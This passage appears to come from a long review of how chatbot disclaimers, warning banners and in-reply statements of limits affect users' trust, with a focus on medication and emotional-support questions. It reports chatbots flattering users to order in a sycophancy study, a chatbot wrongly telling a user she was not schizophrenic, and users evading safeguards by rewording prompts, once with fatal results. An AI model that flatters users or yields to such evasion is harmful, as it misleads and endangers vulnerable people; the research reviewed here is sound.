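These figures are impressive for a few sentences of text, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot. The students read the warning because reading was their task, and the researchers excluded 32 people who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. Such exclusions are normal in a survey, but a real banner also has to work on people who skim.

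The help-seeking questions also share a weakness with the study's "calibrated trust" scale, because students could score higher on either just by repeating the warning they had read.

The experiment gives good evidence that people understand such a warning and don't resent it. But it measured only intentions and opinions, so it doesn't show whether people would then phone a counsellor. The students were also not very distressed on average (about 2.6 out of 5), and none had just received a kind reply from an AI late at night.

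### A banner above a real conversation

A much larger experiment put banners above a working chatbot, with less encouraging results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They preregistered the study, committing to their predictions and analysis in advance. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

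One group saw no banner. Another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third group's banner added the warning, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw that warning plus a statement that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed in view throughout the eight-turn conversation.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both specific warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning. The warnings also did not reliably change how right people thought they had been, or whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

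Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The evidence is strongest for people's intentions to repair the conflict. The longest warning changed these intentions by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations in the wrong direction, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15, the researchers' preset smallest effect of interest.

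There is weaker evidence that the two specific warnings reduced people's belief that they had been right. The estimated reductions were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. The confidence intervals include both no effect and a reduction of about 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small effect on people's judgement that even this large study could not confirm.

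Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that someone might distrust a chatbot and still follow its lead because a warning addresses deliberate judgement, while flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling the banners left intact. They cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads others but doubt that it is misleading them.

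The wording may also have been too weak. According to the banner, the chatbot "may" agree with a user who is wrong, but the researchers had told it to take the user's side every time. The banner also gave users no way to check. They could learn more from a suggestion such as "Ask a friend how the other person might see this", but the study did not include a banner like that.

The participants reported their intentions, as Zhang's students did, and nobody recorded whether they apologised. The result may also not apply to other banners. A warning about medication, for example, could work better than one about flattery because it can name a specific action, such as phoning a pharmacist. But these participants had talked about a real problem of their own, and the banner was about that conversation. Their small and uncertain changes are therefore a better guide for emotional support than the large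 effects in the vignette experiment.

### Showing people how a medical AI fails

A developer could also demonstrate a weakness rather than describe it. Ventura and colleagues tried this in their skin-lesion experiment, which they had preregistered. Everyone first learned how the system worked and how accurate it was overall. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of five introductions:

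- no example predictions;
- two examples in which the AI was confident;
- two examples in which it was unconfident;
- one confident and one unconfident example;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

People who saw the demonstration scored 3.99 out of 5 on a check of whether they had taken in the limitations, compared with 3.40 in the other groups. Yet they trusted the individual predictions more than people who had seen no examples, averaging 0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for factors such as people's general willingness to trust AI. There was a similar difference on a general trust questionnaire, but it did not hold after the same adjustment.

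The experiment gives no clear sign that disclosing the limitation changed trust. People who saw the demonstration had also seen two example predictions, which could explain their higher trust. The fairest comparison is with the people who saw one example of each kind and no demonstration, and their trust was not significantly different.

The cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 images, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's case-by-case trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction explained only about another 3%.

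However, part of that contrast comes from how the gaps are calculated. Several of them compare trust with the AI's performance on a particular set, so the set would explain much of the variation even if everyone gave identical ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%, so experience had at most a slight advantage over information.

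The participants' experience was also limited because they never learned the correct diagnoses. They could judge a prediction only by the image and the other information on the screen, such as a reliability score. This may be why their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Users of emotional support are in a similar position, since they seldom find out whether advice was right. They also can't identify a wrong answer just from knowing how an AI generally fails. Someone who knows that blurring can mislead the AI still can't tell whether it has misread her own sharp photograph. Similarly, a user who knows that chatbots lack her medical history may not realise which missing fact would change the advice.

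The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. The participants rated images of strangers' skin and never had to decide whether to see a doctor. The AI also gave them scores and a map of the image, without the warmth of a chatbot's reply. If experience does outweigh an introduction, warmth could make users' trust less accurate, because their experience would consist of replies that felt good whether or not the advice was sound.

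### Nutrition labels and the role a tool claims

Two proposals from 2026 would make capability statements more standard. Jeon and colleagues propose an AI "nutrition label" that states in plain language what a chatbot is for. The young adults in their workshop wanted to know a chatbot's limits from the start. One had asked ChatGPT for support with grief and received a list of techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Several turns later, it switched to crisis resources and referrals. Participants called this an "accountability gap", because people might reveal their most painful experiences before learning that the chatbot would not continue.

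The proposed label would list the functions that only licensed professionals should perform. It would also state the purpose of a chatbot's mental health support and what other help a user needs alongside it, much as a vitamin label states what calcium does and that supplements don't replace a healthy diet.

The most original part of the proposal is its distinction between what an AI cannot do and what it is not allowed to do. A text chatbot can't take a blood sample, for example, but it can easily write something that looks like a diagnosis. Workshop participants tended to treat refusals as obstacles, and described getting round them by rewording the request or starting a new conversation. Jeon and colleagues hope that people who understand the reason for a boundary will respect it. But a user who learns that the chatbot is able to diagnose her may instead try harder to make it do so.

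Knowing the facts in a capability statement may not be enough to change what people expect from a chatbot. Participants who acknowledged that chatbots are not licensed therapists still asked one to talk to them like a counsellor. One participant complained that the chatbot wouldn't tell her whether she was right or wrong, although a human counsellor often wouldn't either.

*Framing Responsible Design of AI Mental Well-Being Support* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers first decide what they are promising. The paper draws on interviews with 24 experts in technology, health policy, ethics and clinical care, and on an analysis of more than 100 American policy documents, to develop four comparisons with familiar products and services.

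| | Guarantees relief for a specific condition | Promises general improvement, with little or no guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Like a product | Over-the-counter drug: a therapy chatbot that has passed clinical trials | Nutritional supplement: a chatbot that offers a proven therapy but doesn't guarantee to deliver it effectively |
| Like a service | Primary care provider: a chatbot that guarantees effective therapy or, failing that, a referral to clinical care | Yoga instructor: an AI journal that guides users' reflection |

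An AI tool's role affects what its banner should put first. For tools that act like drugs or primary care, the experts' main concerns were safety, effectiveness and equal access, so users need to know what the trials found and for whom. For tools that act like supplements or yoga instructors, the experts worried less about whether the tool worked and more about people using it instead of seeing a clinician or spending time with friends. A journaling app's banner can say that the app guarantees nothing, but it should make very clear that the app doesn't replace treatment.

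Some of the experts thought supplement-like tools were acceptable as long as nobody used them instead of clinical care. Others objected that designing a tool of such limited use is not responsible. A company might also prefer the supplement label because it requires less proof.

The scheme fits general assistants badly, although these are the products most people use for emotional support. The experts wanted every tool to have an "active ingredient", a proven way of improving well-being, and considered it risky to use a tool with no specified active ingredient, such as off-the-shelf ChatGPT. Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that the same tool may be making everyday conversation one moment and responding to thoughts of self-harm the next. The office worker's chatbot would need one label when she opens it to fix a formula and another when she asks about her tablets, and there is no way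 to know in advance which conversation she will have.

Neither research team tested a label on users, and one of the experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed doubted that labels would change behaviour. This expert pointed out that people eat potato chips with the nutrition label in front of them, and that someone who felt good about using ChatGPT yesterday has little reason to stop because of a label today. Cooper and colleagues agree that prominent warnings won't solve the problem alone, though the warnings may deter some vulnerable users. They want designers to find ways to shape the interaction itself so that a chatbot doesn't replace clinical care and human company.

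## Disclaimers attached to answers

ChatGPT displays a disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. An office worker sees the same disclaimer under a spreadsheet formula and under an answer about her antidepressant.

### What has to happen for a disclaimer to work

For a disclaimer to work, a user has to notice it, understand it, decide that it applies to the answer she is reading, and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) draws a similar sequence from earlier research on warnings.

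Each step depends on the one before, so the losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users notice a disclaimer, 80% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to them, and half of those act on it. Then only 12% of users act on the disclaimer (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the share who notice it falls to 20% after a month, only 4% act on it.

"AI can make mistakes" is easy to read but doesn't describe the mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 American participants only that sentence and the rest a series of cards describing specific risks, with examples from health conversations. One participant who saw the cards said they had known that AI was not fully accurate but not "how convincingly it could be presented as facts". The added detail misled another participant, who took an example about privacy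 to mean that an AI could retrieve a real patient's medical records.

People who understand a warning may still think it is meant for someone else. One of Zhou's participants worried about other users but not about themselves, and another guessed that the bad examples didn't match their experience because they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT. A warning about the user's topic is harder to dismiss. Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about general risks, although both sets used health examples.

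People who intend to check an answer tend not to follow through. Many card readers wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that over-reliance persisted even when people had access to fact-checking. Checking can also fail. The office worker might look up her drug, find a page that matches the chatbot's general advice, and feel reassured, although neither reflects what happened the last time she stopped taking it.

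Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI. Nearly all the experiments measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. So when a disclaimer fails in such an experiment, it is hard to tell which of these steps went wrong.

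### How people stop seeing warnings

People pay less attention to a warning when they see it repeatedly. This effect, called habituation, mainly affects the first step. Much of the evidence comes from computer security. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped the second time people saw a warning.

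Some of that drop is harmless, because people don't need 15 seconds to reread a sentence they already know. The important question is whether they still heed the warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less over time. When the appearance of the warnings kept changing, the rate fell far more slowly and was still high at the end.

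Clinicians also start to ignore alerts in electronic patient records. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. A 5% increase in repeated alerts reduced acceptance by a further 10%. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between having too much to process and becoming desensitised to a repeated alert, either of which may be the cause. Overloaded doctors need fewer alerts, but changing how an alert looks might be enough if they are desensitised. Desensitisation seems the more likely problem for a chatbot's disclaimer, because it is a single familiar line.

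Many security warnings also have an advantage over most chatbot disclaimers because they interrupt the user and require a click. A line at the edge of the screen requires no action, so people can ignore it from the first day. *When information security depends on font size* notes that people can disregard even a new warning because it resembles notices they already know. Models themselves add a disclaimer to few mental health answers (11% in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026)), so regular users probably see the fixed line on the screen more often than any other disclaimer.

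Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new users and for tools people open only occasionally, so it may work less well for the office worker, who has used her chatbot for a year.

### A disclaimer on law-test questions

The most favourable result for a plain disclaimer comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment with LSAT questions and jars of beans. Each of the 400 participants answered two questions of each kind and saw one of four randomly assigned versions of GPT-4o's advice:

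- the ordinary advice, as a control;
- the same advice followed by "Remember to verify this information" and a note that the chatbot might not know the person's full situation;
- advice with the words that the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink;
- advice that implied an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out.

The table gives all the results. RLR is the share of good advice followed, RSR is the share of bad advice ignored, and a higher ARR means more appropriate reliance. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

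| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSAT** | | | | |
| RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| ARR | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| **Beans: any shift towards the advice counts as reliance** | | | | |
| RLR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| RSR | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| ARR | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| **Beans: a shift of more than half counts** | | | | |
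| RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| ARR | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| **Beans: only near-total adoption counts** | | | | |
| RLR | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| RSR | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| ARR | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

On the LSAT, people without a disclaimer followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad advice, while people with one followed 71% of the good and 44% of the bad. The disclaimer was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved appropriate reliance on the LSAT. People also followed less bad advice there with highlighting or implied answers, but they seemed to follow less good advice too, though that drop wasn't significant. On the bean task, none of the changes significantly improved appropriate reliance.

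On the LSAT, people who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence when they followed bad advice than when they followed good advice, which was not true of any other group. Across all four groups, people gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after making the right one. The disclaimer added little time, whereas people took far longer with the implied answers.

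The disclaimer improved ARR, but the evidence is fragile. The improvement only just reached conventional significance (p = 0.04), and neither the rise in good advice followed nor the fall in bad advice followed was clearly significant alone. The table contains 36 comparisons with the control group, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance even if nothing worked. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many LSAT questions they got right in the end. People who saw the disclaimer still followed bad advice 44% of the time.

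The difference between the tasks may explain why the disclaimer helped with LSAT questions but not with estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues asked people not to use outside sources, so they could only "verify this information" by thinking again. That is useful on the LSAT, where the question contains everything needed to test an answer, but it can't reveal how many beans are hidden in the middle of a jar. The office worker's question is more like the bean task, because rereading the chatbot's advice won't tell her how her body will react to a lower dose.

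The experiment was also short and had nothing to do with health. Half the participants finished within ten minutes, and participants could earn at most 26 cents for correct answers. They had no time to get used to the disclaimer and no reason to want the bad advice to be true.

### Disclaimers on medical answers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three ambiguous cases, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. The half who saw the warning prominently displayed changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the half who saw no warning.

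The title makes a stronger claim than the data support. The students already had little trust in ChatGPT, giving its advice about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis after a warning runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without one. The researchers also wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not clearly a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those warned explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. The difference could reflect closer thought or chance (p = 0.059).

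Unlike most patients, medical students can make their own diagnosis. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Of the chatbot's 15 replies, ten were accurate and seven carried a disclaimer.

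Disclaimers had no consistent relation to whether people said they would seek a second opinion. For replies with a disclaimer, the share who said they would ranged from 50% for a rash to 89% for heartburn. For replies without a disclaimer, it reached about 88% in two cases. The lowest figure given for replies without a disclaimer, 40.9%, is inconsistent with the paper's other percentages. Accuracy mattered much more, with inaccurate replies scoring about two points lower than accurate ones on a seven-point trust scale.

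The survey can't separate the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of the advice's quality, because it did not vary the two independently. Six of the seven replies with a disclaimer were accurate, as were four of the eight without. The one inaccurate reply with a disclaimer claimed that heartburn "is never dangerous", and 89% of people wanted a second opinion after reading it. Among the replies without a disclaimer, the three that drew the most interest in a second opinion were also inaccurate, so people may have been reacting to bad advice rather than to the presence or absence of a disclaimer. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone read the exchanges in the same order.

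Denecke and Gabarron themselves judged the accuracy of the replies, without asking a clinician. Some of the errors were probably easier to spot than those in Shekar and colleagues' experiment, where people trusted low-accuracy answers about as much as doctors' answers. Even so, 36% of Denecke and Gabarron's participants agreed that the inaccurate reply about the headache was accurate. That reply attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water.

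The low figure for the rash also isn't necessarily a failure, since the advice was accurate and the rash was meant to be harmless.

### Can a disclaimer make a chatbot seem more honest?

People often seem more trustworthy when they admit the limits of their knowledge. If users react to disclaimers the same way, disclaimers could increase the over-trust they were meant to reduce. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox and reports finding it in a survey of 52 people, who gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top.

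The claim rests on open comments, such as one from a respondent who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Testing it would require comparing trust in paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, which the paper doesn't do. The paper does report ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced people's opinions, but these can't replace that comparison. They averaged 3.40 out of 5 for bold print, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small print, and placement had no significant effect.

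People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question evidently measured something else, perhaps a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. The same problem undermines Todkar's suggestion that users had stopped noticing banners. In the paragraphs about AI, the banner scored 3.11, almost the same as the 3.12 for no disclaimer.

By contrast, larger experiments have mostly found that disclaimers lower trust. Zhou and colleagues found that general trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the risk cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only "AI can make mistakes". Those who read the cards also scored lower on a set of beliefs that included whether AI assistants are honest. The specific warnings in the banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also lowered trust, including moral trust. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people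 answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with an admission of uncertainty, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often.

None of these experiments compared trust with and without the usual one-line disclaimer. Zhou's comparison group saw that line, and the other two studies used more pointed wording. The usual line could still raise trust slightly, and some people clearly do read it as a sign of honesty. But on present evidence, developers have little reason to omit a warning for fear that it will increase users' trust.

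A more plausible side effect seems to be that a warning could give people a false sense that they understand how a chatbot works, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. They cite research in which such a feeling increased reliance. A user who thinks "I know it makes mistakes, so I would notice one" may become less careful without thinking the chatbot any more honest.

### Who the disclaimer protects

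Critics suspect that disclaimers exist mainly to protect companies. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* argues that medical disclaimers may be necessary to limit AI companies' liability, but that using them inconsistently is unlikely to improve users' trust or health. This is an opinion rather than a finding, because the study examined chatbots' recommendations and did not measure users' health. The study did find that whether a chatbot refused to recommend a remedy depended more on the product and the date than on the complaint, which the researchers attributed to software changes. A safeguard designed around users would depend on how serious the complaint was.

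Disclosing that a chatbot can make mistakes may also give companies only limited protection. Blanchard and colleagues infer this from *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot had given a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The inference is reasonable, but the case involved correct information on another page rather than a warning beside the answer, and a court could treat an explicit "not medical advice" differently.

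A disclaimer that a company adds for legal reasons can still help users, so the motive doesn't settle whether it should stay. The case for keeping it is that it takes up little space and sometimes works. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, a warning led participants to rate fabricated AI answers as less accurate without lowering their ratings of genuine ones. A disclaimer should do that, although rating an answer is easier than deciding whether to act on it. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a constant disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. If a disclaimer led one user in 200 to phone a pharmacist before changing a dose, it would be worth the space, but a trial the size of Kıyak's would be too small to detect that effect.

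However, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier. Describing where an AI tends to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Both measures take more work than a fixed disclaimer, and developers who believe the disclaimer is enough may not do that work. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke doubts that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough and places much of the responsibility on developers, whose design choices, such as letting a chatbot call itself "I", affect how human it seems. A company can also undo its own disclaimer by advertising the product as reliable.

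People who learn to ignore a grey disclaimer under every recipe and spreadsheet may also ignore a similar-looking line with the number of a crisis service. Developers can reduce that risk by making urgent notices look nothing like routine ones.

Chatbots should therefore show a disclaimer, but it should count for very little in assessing whether they are safe for medication questions. It should probably count for even less in emotional support. Zhou and colleagues asked people how comfortable they would feel using an LLM or a search engine for five kinds of help. The risk cards shifted preferences away from the LLM by 0.29 standard deviations for medical questions and 0.30 for help in living with a condition. The shift for coping with stress or anxiety was similar (0.25) but fell just short of statistical significance. For companionship it was only 0.07, and people preferred the LLM regardless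 of what they had read. That preference may be sensible, since a list of web pages offers little companionship. But "check important info" doesn't help someone who wants to feel less alone, because she isn't asking for a fact that she could check.

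## Limits the model states in conversation

A chatbot can also state its limits within a reply, in words that fit the user's last message. To do this well, the model has to detect when the subject turns to medication, mental health or something else where a mistake could do harm. It then states what it can offer and what it cannot judge, and refers the user to a person who can judge it.

A fixed disclaimer appears whatever the subject, but a model states a limit in conversation only if it detects that one is needed. If a user asks a chatbot to polish an email telling her doctor that she stopped her tablets on Monday, a model that treats the request as editing may correct the punctuation and not mention the tablets. When the model does state a limit, she will probably read it, because it is part of the answer she asked for. Limits published elsewhere are easier to miss. *A Checklist for Trustworthy,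 Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Woebot's website described the chatbot as unsuitable for crises, but that crucial information was often hard to find on the company's pages.

### One message, two replies

Take the office worker's question about stopping her antidepressant after two good months. One possible reply cuts her off:

> I'm not able to give medical advice. Please consult a qualified healthcare professional.

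Another stays with her question:

> I'm glad the last two months have been better. I can explain why doctors usually lower the dose in steps and what withdrawal can feel like. I can't judge whether this is the right time for you to stop, because that depends on your dose, how long you've taken the tablets and what happened if you stopped before. Your prescriber can judge that, and a pharmacist may be able to talk to you today. It's safer not to stop suddenly in the meantime. Is something about the tablets bothering you?

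Both replies leave the decision to a professional. The first gives no reason, so she can't tell whether her question was dangerous, forbidden or just beyond the chatbot's knowledge, and she may stop taking the tablets anyway. The second warns her about the danger of stopping suddenly, which is useful to know even if she never phones anyone. Its closing question might also reveal a side effect that her prescriber should know about.

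However, she may respond to the second reply by typing in the missing facts, her dose and history, and could then reasonably expect a verdict. A better reply would also mention a limit that more information can't remove, such as that a prescriber, unlike the model, will see her again in a few weeks and change the plan if she gets worse.

### What therapists explain at the start

Clients in psychotherapy don't usually have to discover the limits of the service by running into them. Pendse and colleagues describe how a therapist begins with role induction, which can cover:

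- what support the therapist offers, and how the relationship differs from a friendship or a romance;
- the limits of confidentiality, before the client says anything sensitive;
- the method the therapist uses and why sessions follow a particular structure;
- what the client can do if she doesn't feel supported.

The therapist may add that the client is the expert on her own experience, which makes it easier to object when a question seems wrong for her.

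A general chatbot tends to keep the same expert manner when the conversation moves from spreadsheets to matters the user knows more about, such as her own medical history. Pendse and colleagues cite a case in which a chatbot told a user that she "wasn't actually schizophrenic", and she stopped taking her medication.

One proposal adapts role induction for chatbots. When a user begins to ask about mental health or broad philosophical questions, the chatbot would describe the role it can play, the kinds of data behind it, how it produces replies and where it can't help. It would then ask what support the user wants and store the answer in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every message, so later replies can refer to it.

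Unlike a therapist, a chatbot that waits for a sensitive subject can't explain the limits of confidentiality until the user has already disclosed something. Distress would also make new information hard to absorb at that point, so the message would have to be short. It could probably leave out the account of the chatbot's training data. The office worker needs to know that the chatbot hasn't seen her records, and she wouldn't learn that from a sentence about web pages and books.

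Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that extra steps might put off people who turn to chatbots because they can start talking at once. They also warn that added information could make a reply seem better founded than it is, leaving users less vigilant. They call for research with users and suggest measuring people's sense of agency and whether they find the support acceptable. Both measures are sensible, but neither would show whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

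### Safeguards that arrive without a reason

People can feel shocked and rejected when a chatbot doesn't explain its limits. Participants in three interview studies cited by Pendse and colleagues (Siddals et al., Song et al. and Jung et al.) reacted this way when automatic safeguards restricted their conversations, particularly if they couldn't see why one topic was off limits and another was allowed. Many had turned to the chatbot in intense distress, when they couldn't find or afford other help.

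Some participants tried to get around these limits. They asked the chatbot to act as a particular kind of therapist, learned by trial and error what it would permit, and in two of the studies wrote prompts to bypass the safeguards. Bypassing safeguards can be very dangerous. Pendse and colleagues recount a news report about a teenager who obtained information about suicide this way and later took his own life.

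An explanation might not have prevented any of this. Interviews can record how a refusal felt, but not how the same person would have reacted to a better one. A reason may even help someone reword a forbidden request, as participants in the workshop on AI "nutrition labels" already did after a refusal. An explanation seems most likely to help if the chatbot then offers something else. A person in a crisis still needs a reply after the model declines to discuss methods of suicide, and the model can ask whether she is safe and help her contact someone.

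### What current models tell patients and clinicians

In *Curbside Chatbots*, a November 2026 audit, Flathers and colleagues examined what 41 models from eight developers recommend for mental health problems. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, 17 of which covered conditions such as depression, panic disorder and schizophrenia. The other two covered situations that probably needed no treatment, one involving ordinary stress and the other grief three weeks after a spouse's death.

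Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Each version ended with one of five questions, an open request for a recommendation or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The researchers sent every combination to every model three times, which produced 35,055 replies (19 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 41). Another model recorded whether each reply recommended a professional and whether it included a disclaimer.

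| Who seemed to be asking | Recommended consulting a professional | Said it was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or caregiver | 95% | 14% |
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |
| All replies | 85% | 11% |

Hardly any models had a disclaimer rate close to the average. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. Disclaimers were most common in replies about medication, where 21% included one.

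The referral figures are approximate. Two human coders working on a sample of replies agreed only 77% of the time on whether a reply recommended a professional. They found a referral in 74% of replies, compared with 85% for the model that did the coding. Part of the gap between clinicians and patients may come from how the cases were written. The clinician's version named the diagnosis for all 17 conditions and the patient's version for only seven, so the missing diagnosis may have affected the replies as well as who was asking. The researchers also tested the models without the added instructions, memory and safety systems of consumer products, so ChatGPT users may get different replies.

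The models also varied how much they told people depending on who was asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. In reply to the open question, models recommended it to clinicians 92% of the time and to patients 18% of the time. When patients asked specifically about medication, models recommended it 79% of the time. Replies to patients and caregivers that named the drug usually mentioned a prescriber (191 of 265) and almost never a dose (4 of 265).

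Caution about a stimulant is reasonable when a model has only a few lines from a stranger. But the model left the drug out of most replies to the open question without stating this limit, so those patients had no way of knowing about the omission. It could have written that medication is an option for some people and that a doctor would need to check whether it was safe for the patient.

Benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, came up in 541 replies about generalised anxiety. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug was not a first choice. These warnings give the patient something definite to ask about.

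Models attach disclaimers to medical answers less often than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) searched for disclaimer phrases in replies to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that interpret images.

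The 11% in the later audit doesn't show that disclaimers have returned, because Flathers and colleagues asked about mental health, tested other models and counted disclaimers differently. They also saw no clear pattern across model generations. Their results show that a model can recommend professional help without giving a disclaimer. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, recommended a professional in every reply to a patient and never included a disclaimer.

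### When nearly everyone gets a referral

If a chatbot recommends a professional to almost everybody, a user learns little from the recommendation about whether she needs one. In an invented example, 100 people write to a chatbot and 20 of them need a clinician. The chatbot refers 98% of those 20 and 94% of the other 80. About 95 people receive a referral, and about 20 of them need it. A user who receives a referral therefore has a 21% chance of needing a clinician, compared with 20% before she asked.

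A more selective chatbot might refer 90% of the people who need a clinician and 25% of those who don't. A referral would then raise her chance of needing a clinician to 47% (18 of the 38 people referred). But this chatbot would fail to refer two people who needed help, whereas the first would miss fewer than one on average. A developer who fears missing a suicidal user has good reason to prefer the first.

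The audit's figures suggest that real models are closer to the first chatbot. The two mild cases, stress and grief, account for 2 in 19 (10.5%) of the replies to patients and caregivers, and only about 5% of the replies to these groups lacked a referral. Even if every reply without a referral was to a mild case, roughly half the replies to the mild cases must still have recommended a professional.

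Yet the models could tell these cases apart. They named an average of 11.8 treatments or resources in reply to the open question, but 1.6 for ordinary stress. When asked to rate a list of options for the stress case, they ranked "no treatment" first or tied for first 93% of the time. A patient who reads "consider speaking to a professional" in both kinds of reply learns little about this difference.

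Developers could keep the referral and vary its urgency. The model might tell one user to call an emergency number now, another to speak to a pharmacist before changing tonight's dose, and a third to mention the problem at her next appointment. It might tell a fourth that a bad week after an argument rarely needs treatment, and explain what would change that. The audit recorded only whether a referral was present, so it can't show how often models already do this. The tests with physical symptoms described earlier suggest that models do it well for chest pain and much worse for vague complaints.

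A routine referral can still be useful. Seventeen of the 19 cases were serious enough that treatment was worth considering, so most of the referrals were probably right. Some users may also not have realised that doctors treat their kind of problem.

Flathers and colleagues doubt that models should go further and give the public only a referral, because people can find the same information through a web search. Giving full answers only to clinicians would require verifying who is asking, and a patient can easily write like a clinician. They favour cautious information for everyone, with frequent audits of models' recommendations.

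### Putting doubt into words

A model can also state a limit by expressing doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues found that first-person doubt made people agree less with an AI search engine and answer medical questions more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Developers face an awkward choice because the wording that worked best also makes the chatbot sound more like a person.

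The exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different introductions.

| Introduction | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
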